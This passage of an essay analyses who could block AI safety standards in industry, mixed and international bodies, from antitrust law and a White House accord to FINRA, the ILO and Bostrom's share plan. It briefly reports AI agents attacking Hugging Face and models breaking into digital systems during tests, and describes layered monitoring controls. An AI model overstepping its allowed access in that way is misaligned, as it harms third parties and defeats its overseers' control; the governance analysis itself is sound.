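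The law also tends to favour weak standards over strong ones. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally acceptable if any competitor can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A mandatory AI test would not qualify and would have to meet the treaty's four conditions instead. In the United States, a 2004 law reduces the damages that a standards organisation can owe, but not those its member companies can owe, and only if the organisation is open, balances different interests and allows appeals.

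Each developer may slow down on its own. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes one company pacing its own models from several competitors doing so together. In a September 2026 lawsuit, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The companies' chief executives had publicly supported a slowdown within days of each other. American courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements, but a plaintiff who proves one can recover three times the loss.

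### The request for an exemption

American companies had little official guidance when the slowdown debate began. The competition agencies' guidelines on cooperation between rivals dated from 2000, and the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The Trump administration opened a consultation on replacements in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) describes the revision as still under way in July. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in April that he was watching how AI companies share information.

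Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because having both could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports all three positions.

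The Justice Department was more open to guidance. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said it might update a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. He also offered to meet any frontier laboratory, but none had asked by September 17, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

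In mid-November, experts were still debating whether to grant an antitrust exemption. Most respondents to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter could reassure companies about joint testing, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

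Europe seems no keener on companies agreeing to slow down. The EU's top competition official said that AI competition mitigates risk, and also raised the need to regulate AI companies (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Developers have another way around the problem in the United States, where competition law lets rivals lobby together for legislation. They could ask Congress for a law that slows all of them down, which would give Congress and the president a veto.

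### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The founding announcement set three conditions for admission. A member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the forum's work. The forum itself defines "frontier model", and whether a commitment is "strong" is a matter of judgement, so the members have a good deal of control over who can join.

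The founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised a charter, an executive board drawn from the companies and an advisory board to guide strategy. Their announcement gave no voting rule. The omission matters less than it would in a regulator, because the forum was set up to share knowledge. It has no power to stop a release, and a company can ignore its recommendations. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

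李 reports that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is meant to have more power, possibly including a direct role in testing. Someone who had worked with the forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

### From a public regulator to the Standards Authority

Technology executives had already weakened one federal plan in the spring. On May 21, President Trump was due to sign an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for government review up to 90 days before release. Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each called him beforehand, and he cancelled the ceremony. OpenAI had supported the original order, according to Tech Times. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the review period to 30 days, kept review voluntary and stated that the order did not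 authorise mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The draft order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry would have gone further, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a body with federal oversight, in line with Demis Hassabis's July proposal. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg thinks neither a public nor a private body should govern AI. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models, but that may not be why he objected.

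The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government stepped in further. This gave the three companies unusual control over the agenda. If the government waits until all three agree, any one of them can delay federal action by holding out, and a company that wants no regulation could do so indefinitely while still taking part in the talks.

OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

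Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would also run its own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up.

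The reports name possible leaders from both parties, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano knows the subject well, but his OpenAI role would be awkward if the authority had to judge an OpenAI model. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

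Much less is known about how the authority would make decisions. Its three organisers are the obvious first members, but the September reports, including Stan's, do not specify its admission rules, voting rule or enforcement powers, and little has come out about its design since. Developers outside the first round, such as Meta, could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

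With only three members, consensus would give each a veto, while a two-thirds rule would let any two outvote the third. The outvoted company could still resign, and the other two might give way to avoid losing a third of the membership and perhaps a third of the budget.

### The White House accord

On September 29, five days after the report on the Standards Authority, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

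- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports.

The accord had no dates until the companies met administration officials on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

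| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. CNA adds that the controls should prevent models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways, which several developers' models did during tests in 2026.

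Each signatory arranges its own checks. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore report that their controls work as intended after very different examinations. A company can also look for a less demanding auditor, and auditors have an incentive to be lenient because the companies they examine pay them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. The companies do face some legal pressure from elsewhere. Under a Justice Department memo of December 3, which cites the accord, prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it fails to prevent misconduct. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo creates no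 new legal duties. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The accord's text is close to Zuckerberg's position. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei wanted a slowdown and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, but the accord requires neither. Meta signed the accord but is expected to be outside the more demanding Standards Authority.

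The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If decisions at those meetings require all six companies to agree, Zuckerberg and Huang will each have a veto. Huang's veto would be odd, because Nvidia mainly supplies the chips the others use to train their models.

### Weak rules for members and strict rules for outsiders

If every member must agree, the least willing company sets the limit, just as the least willing state does in a treaty. The accord fits this pattern, but it is only one case, and the administration's own dislike of regulation may have shaped the text as much as Meta did.

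Companies may also want a rule to be strict if it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Suppose a required test costs $40 million a year. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.2%. For a start-up with revenue of $100 million, it is 40%, and the start-up may have to close or sell itself to one of the companies that wrote the test. (These numbers are invented.)

A body of leading developers could therefore be lax and strict at the same time.

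| Proposed rule | Effect on leading closed developers | Effect on small or open-weight developers | Likely position of the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause at the frontier | They lose part of their lead | They can catch up | Oppose, unless everyone pauses |
| Expensive test before release | A small share of revenue | A large share of revenue | Accept |
| Duty to withdraw a dangerous model after release | They can switch it off | They can't recall public weights | Support |

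The last rule could benefit both safety and the companies proposing it. A dangerous open-weight model is harder to withdraw, so a rule that excludes it may still be justified. The body would need to publish its evidence, and someone other than a competitor would need to judge it.

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the leading American laboratories as forming a cartel. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to a small group of companies writing them under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with these laboratories, so he has an interest in the outcome.

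An American case from the 1980s shows how incumbents can use a vote to keep out a rival product. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. Many local governments copied the code into law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of the steel companies.

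The association's vote had force because governments adopted its code. Similarly, a certificate from the Standards Authority would do little to exclude anyone until governments, insurers or large customers required it. Weak rules for members are a more immediate danger than exclusion, but that could change quickly if the American government made the authority's tests a condition of selling to federal agencies.

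The main argument for accepting these risks is that developers know more than legislators and can act sooner. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that advances in AI had made a House task force's proposals obsolete, and Congress remained deadlocked. The six companies signed their accord within weeks of Amodei's call for a slowdown. But they moved quickly partly because they left out the difficult parts, such as a common test and a penalty for failing it.

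Developers' expertise is a reason to let their engineers help design tests. It is a weaker reason to let their executives decide what score is safe enough, because that decision affects people who have no vote in the company. A body could give developers a majority on its technical committees but a minority on the board that sets pass marks.

### The chemical industry's record

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies in several countries adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution and accident prevention, but in its early years the programme had no independent inspections, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

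Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 American chemical facilities owned by some 1,500 companies. The data came from a public register to which factories must report toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

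Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that a badge is most valuable to a company with a poor reputation, especially if nobody checks whether the company deserves it. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study did not account for.

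Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this. Their result for pollution was also poor, with members' plants emitting about 16% more than comparable plants, weighted by toxicity. But in a second study they found that the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on others. Companies may therefore follow a rule that carries no sanctions when doing so serves their interests.

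By this reasoning, AI developers might honour a voluntary standard for protecting model weights from theft, because the weights are their own property. A voluntary promise to delay a profitable release would be much less reliable. The White House accord adds external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but it has no more sanctions than Responsible Care had then.

### The nuclear operators' institute

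American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The chief executives learn the grades at a meeting with their peers, but the grades aren't public.

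The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them. American law also makes every operator help pay for a large accident at another company's reactor. Each company therefore had a reason to want strict inspections of the others and to accept them itself.

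INPO still needed a government regulator behind it. It had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a severe criticism of their management, and the two top executives left within months. The industry's insurer added pressure by using INPO's judgements to set premiums.

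The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. INPO was responsible for only part of this improvement, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

| Condition | American nuclear operators | Frontier developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every plant operator | Three companies plan the Standards Authority; six signed the accord |
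| Competition between members | Little at first, since most were regional monopolies | Intense |
| Inspection | Common standards and visiting teams | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Another member's accident | Operators share the cost by law | Mostly damage to the industry's reputation |
| Government power behind the body | A regulator that can close a plant | No general power to require tests before release |

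AI developers share some of the operators' fear of one another's accidents. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei used the incident to argue that the whole industry should slow down. But an accident at one AI company can also send its customers to a rival, which was hardly possible when each town had one electricity supplier.

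INPO's inspection method would be hard to copy for the same reason. A nuclear operator could let an engineer from another company examine its control room without losing customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better competing model. Amodei's proposal avoids this by giving permanent access to independent evaluators such as METR, which would have no product to sell, though they would know less about running a frontier laboratory than a rival's engineers.

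## Bodies that seat governments and firms together

A mixed body gives governments and companies seats in the same organisation, unlike the institute that American nuclear operators set up, which the government regulator did not join. A mixed body can use developers' knowledge without leaving every decision to them, but some kinds of seat let companies block a safety standard.

### Four ways to give companies a place

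The weakest role a company can have is to advise without a vote. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, has 13 advisory committees that comment on proposed rules (FINRA, *Governance*). Advisers may still persuade the voters to reject a standard if nobody else knows what a test would cost.

Companies sometimes help write principles that no governing body votes on. On December 4, 2026, executives from six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, attended King Charles III's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

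A body can also give companies a minority of the seats on its board, such as seven of 21. If a standard needs a simple majority, 11 refusals block it, so the companies need four allies to do so. If it needs two thirds, eight refusals are enough and they need only one ally.

| Place for companies | Can one company block? | Can companies block together? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without a vote | No | No |
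| Minority of board seats | No, unless the board needs consensus | Usually only with allies |
| Separate voting group | Only if the group is very small or needs consensus | Yes |
| Shares in a joint project | Only with a very large holding | Yes, if their shares carry enough votes |

Shares don't always carry votes. William MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, for example, would sell companies equity without any.

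### Demis Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body that the government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman in August, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks regularly, so a developer could come under the rules without changing anything. At first the body would design its safety tests with the developers' help. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

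| Stage | What developers would do | What the body could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Share a model up to 30 days before release | Nothing |
| Condition of market entry | Pass the tests before deploying a model in the United States | Deployment in the American market |
| Coordinated slowdown | Slow development together | Possibly training itself |

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would still count as taking part. The second stage would begin once the tests had proved "effective and robust", but Hassabis gives no date and doesn't say who would decide whether they had. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory.

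The essay gives even less detail on the slowdown. The body could coordinate one "if deemed necessary", but it is unclear whether the board, the government or the developers would make that judgment.

The essay specifies only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. It doesn't give their numbers or mention seats for developers or governments. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with Hassabis, reports that he wants most seats to go to independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award for computing. Industry, government and open-source representatives would hold the rest.

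An independent majority can adopt a standard alone only if the board decides by simple majority. If 11 of 21 members were independent and the board needed two thirds, eight of the other ten could block a standard that all 11 supported. Neither the essay nor the interview gives a voting rule.

The Trump administration considered a similar regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises American financial markets. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. Banks might want stricter tests than developers do because banks have to defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Hassabis had hoped his proposed body would be working by the end of 2026, but the federal effort stalled, and the three leading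 developers began planning their own authority.

### FINRA's board and its supervisor

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, as his model. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*). The current board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and FINRA's chief executive.

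The public governors therefore have half of the 22 seats. If all the governors vote and a decision needs 12 votes, the public governors need one more vote to pass a rule, and the industry governors can block it with one more vote, such as the chief executive's.

Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors on the board of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Three of those seats are reserved for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones, so the largest brokers can't fill them all. An AI body could reserve seats for start-ups in the same way, though this would be harder with only half a dozen frontier developers.

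A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but former brokerage executives can qualify. The current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley. Such people understand the business they oversee, but the *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, warns that public governors who share the industry's outlook may provide only "a veneer of investor protection".

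Critics also question FINRA's results. Kahn quotes a former FINRA enforcement chief as saying its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than comply. SLCG, a consulting firm that works on investor lawsuits, found that FINRA labelled no firms as high-risk in its first year with the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG is an outsider working from public records, but its finding suggests that a public majority among the non-executive governors doesn't guarantee strict enforcement.

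The SEC gives FINRA's rules more force than a voluntary industry code. The rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also delete them or add its own. Brokers who defeat a proposal at FINRA may therefore face a similar rule from the SEC.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) would strengthen this threat by letting a government supervisor ask the AI body for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Blocking a proposal would then no longer preserve the status quo, so developers would have a reason to accept a compromise. But the threat works only if the supervisor is willing to act. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a president who opposed AI rules could stop the supervisor from writing any.

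Thomas would also give the supervisor control over which developers the rules cover, because existing members would have an interest in drawing the line to suit themselves. He would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. He admits that this threshold measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do, and a more efficient developer could stay below it with an equally capable model.

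Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. With 13 independents and ten industry governors, the independents could reach a majority of 12 with one vote to spare, so the industry could not veto the rules. But a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so five of the ten industry governors could veto any candidate to supervise the industry.

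Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test an American model's hacking abilities. In the longer run, he favours having each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. This would depend on whether the United States and China trusted each other's results.

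### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

Nine days after Hassabis's essay, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy critique the plan. They accept that a body like FINRA could work, but worry that the plan leaves open most of the choices that would determine whether anyone trusts it. Two of the three previously advised American government agencies on AI.

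| Problem | Their remedy |
|---|---|
| Companies would pay the body that judges them | Use only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", and let companies pay for shared testing tools |
| Companies decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time | Tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models |
| Allies may not trust a body that American companies fund | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
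| Public members' own interests may change over time | Put standards, testing tools and evaluations in separate institutions, and adopt conflict-of-interest rules |

They compare the plan's funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An AI company that paid a large part of the body's budget could threaten to leave, which would give it a de facto veto even if it held no seats.

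Their remedy requires money from another source, which they don't name. Testing is expensive, and Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. He would fund the body with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would reduce the influence of any one developer, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and either build AI or own stakes in companies that do.

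A company can obstruct an evaluator just as effectively by refusing access to a model. Multi-year agreements would make it harder for the company to withdraw access after an unfavourable result, provided they set a penalty for withdrawal.

Nguyen and colleagues call the gradual change in a board's outlook "composition drift". A public governor might join with no ties to developers, then start consulting for one or hoping for a job there. Counting public seats wouldn't reveal the change. Having separate institutions define safety and run the tests would limit the damage, because a board that drifted towards the industry's views would no longer control both. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a defence research institution such as RAND and a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology coordinate the evaluations together.

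Reserved seats would give allies information and a chance to argue, but not necessarily a veto. On a board of 21, four allied governments would need seven more votes to block a decision that requires a simple majority, and four more to block one that requires two-thirds. Allies may not need seats to trust such a body. Kahn notes that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But the American government pays for part of that agency's work and can punish companies that mislead it, so the agency may be easier to trust than a body that developers fund and join voluntarily.

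The critique also covers secrecy and measurement. A test could reveal a capability that the government wants to classify, so the body would need rules in advance on what it tells the public, the developer and intelligence agencies. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's continuing safety process instead of a model's score on one day, because benchmarks quickly become too easy and models keep changing.

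### The Global Fund's two groups

The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board has 20 voting members. According to the Global Fund's *Constituencies*, half represent donors and half represent implementers, the countries and groups that carry out or depend on the programmes. Eight other members, including a representative of the World Health Organization, cannot vote.

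If the Global Fund's board can't reach consensus, the bylaws require a proposal to win two thirds of the votes in each of two groups, donors and implementers. With all members present, that means seven of the ten members in each group. Any four members of the same group can therefore block a proposal that the other 16 support, but six members split evenly between the groups can't.

Companies share one seat in the donor group, and private foundations share another. To block a decision, the two would need two donor governments to join them. The United States also has only one vote and would need three allies, although it has given more money than any other donor. It could, however, reduce its contributions if it disliked the result.

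Three of the ten implementer seats belong to non-governmental organisations and affected communities. These three members need only one government in their group to block a decision, so they have more power than the companies.

### The International Labour Organization's three groups

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has set standards for working conditions since 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and each delegate votes individually. Governments therefore have half the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each.

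A convention, the ILO's name for a treaty, needs two thirds of the votes cast by delegates present to be adopted. Suppose 100 states send full delegations of four and every delegate votes yes or no. The convention then needs 267 of the 400 votes, so 134 no votes block it.

| Group | Votes | Extra votes it needs to block |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 200 | None |
| Employers | 100 | 34 |
| Workers | 100 | 34 |
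| Employers and workers together | 200 | None |

In the International Labour Organization (ILO), employers can't block a convention without allies, because governments and workers can adopt it with 300 votes. The three groups have equal voting power in the committees that draft conventions, so any two united groups can outvote the third.

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* stops a state from increasing the employers' share of votes by leaving out its workers' delegate. If the state names only one of these two delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote. A similar rule for AI could prevent a government from bringing a developer to a meeting without anyone to represent the public.

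Employers have also blocked a convention by abstaining. A vote at the ILO is void if too few delegates vote yes or no. In 2005 most employers abstained on a convention for fishing crews, which received 288 votes in favour and 8 against, one vote short of the minimum total. The conference adopted a revised convention two years later. An AI body could prevent this by counting everyone present towards the minimum.

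Employers can vote on a convention's text but have no formal say in whether their state ratifies it. Any government can refuse to ratify, so the United States would keep its de facto veto over a testing standard, as it would with any treaty.

### A group of states and a group of developers

If an AI body copied the Global Fund's rule, one group could contain the 20 countries and the European Union that backed the September call for control of frontier AI. The other could contain the six companies in the White House accord, which Reuters lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

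| Counting rule | Votes needed | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| One count of all 27 members | 18 | Any ten members, so the six companies need four governments |
| Separate counts | 14 governments and 4 companies | Any eight governments, or any three companies |

Counting the votes of governments and companies separately would let three companies defeat a standard that 21 governments and three other companies supported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both objected to the American plan for an AI regulator, would need only one more company to block it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three organisers of the planned Standards Authority, supported the standard, SpaceX would have the deciding vote.

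In return, the companies might be more willing to join and share what they know. A company that voted for a standard could also promise by contract to follow it, even if its own government wasn't a member. Such a promise could help with American developers, though American law could still override it.

Larger groups also need more refusals to block a standard. A group of 12 developers would need five, so admitting smaller companies would reduce the leaders' power. But smaller companies might use their votes against expensive tests. Six governments and ten companies signed November's Paris declaration on AI safety. If they formed a body that counted government and company votes separately, any three governments or any four companies could block a standard. Four civil society groups also signed, and if their votes formed a third count, any two of them could block a standard too.

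One solution is to let governments overrule the developers after a delay, much as Intelsat made some decisions easier to pass after 60 days. Developers could use that time to find mistakes in a proposed test. If they still refused, 17 of the 21 governments, for example, could adopt the test without them. Another solution is to count developers' votes separately on test methods but not on how safe a model must be.

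### Nick Bostrom's open global investment

Governments could also buy shares in the developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people, companies and governments around the world invest in one or more companies that build AGI. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it.

In his example, a single American company sells three classes of shares. Each share has the same claim to profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone can buy class A shares, but classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other important parties could receive class C shares. Ownership by any one country and its citizens might be capped at 20%.

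Bostrom's numbers are only an illustration, but they show how little power a large investment might buy. The number of shares in each class was invented for the table.

| Class | Shares | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 900 | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 10,000 | 84.7% |

The holders of class C would own 1% of the company and control it. A country that bought the maximum of 200 shares, all in class A, would have 1.7% of the votes. If every share carried one vote, the same country would have 20%, and three such countries could outvote all the other shareholders.

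A shareholder's vote also gives less power than a veto in an international body. Shareholders usually elect directors, who then decide what to build and release. A government with a fifth of the votes might influence who joined the board, but it couldn't block a dangerous model by voting against it. The host government could block the model by law without owning any shares.

Bostrom calls the result "a kind of dual veto" because either the company or the host government can stop a model's release by withholding support. In a government-run project, the government alone decides. When there are several companies, however, one company's refusal stops only its own model, and Bostrom accepts that a competitor might build something similar.

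Besides using their shares, other governments could apply pressure by regulating the company's products at home or seizing its data centres on their territory. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries digital keys to the company's American data centres, which would keep running only while enough countries sent regular messages. If nine countries held keys and the threshold were four messages, for example, six would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centres down, so no government could do it alone.

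These measures answer the objection that the United States might take over a company that had built AGI. Bostrom also expects wide ownership to help, because influential Americans and foreigners would lose money if the government seized the company. Critics doubt that foreigners would trust any American promise under President Trump. Bostrom replies that foreign investors still buy large amounts of American assets. That shows some confidence in American property law, but property law may not protect access to the models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off foreign customers without touching its owners' shares, so a foreign shareholder would have lost access too.

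Another objection is that votes would go to the rich. Bostrom answers with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and only by them, it would be about 0.96, because 96% of the world's people would own none of it. But the comparison depends on how votes are tied to shares, and his class C shares could make control much less equal than ownership. The plan also looks less equal than a project that gave every country a vote, though Bostrom doubts that the states and companies now leading in AI would support one.

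Some critics object to rewarding founders and early investors who, in their view, made a dangerous technology arrive sooner. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, and that taking property from people who followed the existing rules would be unfair. Heavier taxes would spread the money more widely but not change the founders' voting power.

Rival states might also keep building their own models. Bostrom agrees that shares would not currently persuade them to stop, but thinks a stake in an American company could make them slightly less determined to race. Even that modest effect depends on China being allowed to buy the shares. A US government committee already reviews foreign investments for security risks and can block them or restrict the investors' voting rights, so China might end up with a share of the profits but no vote.
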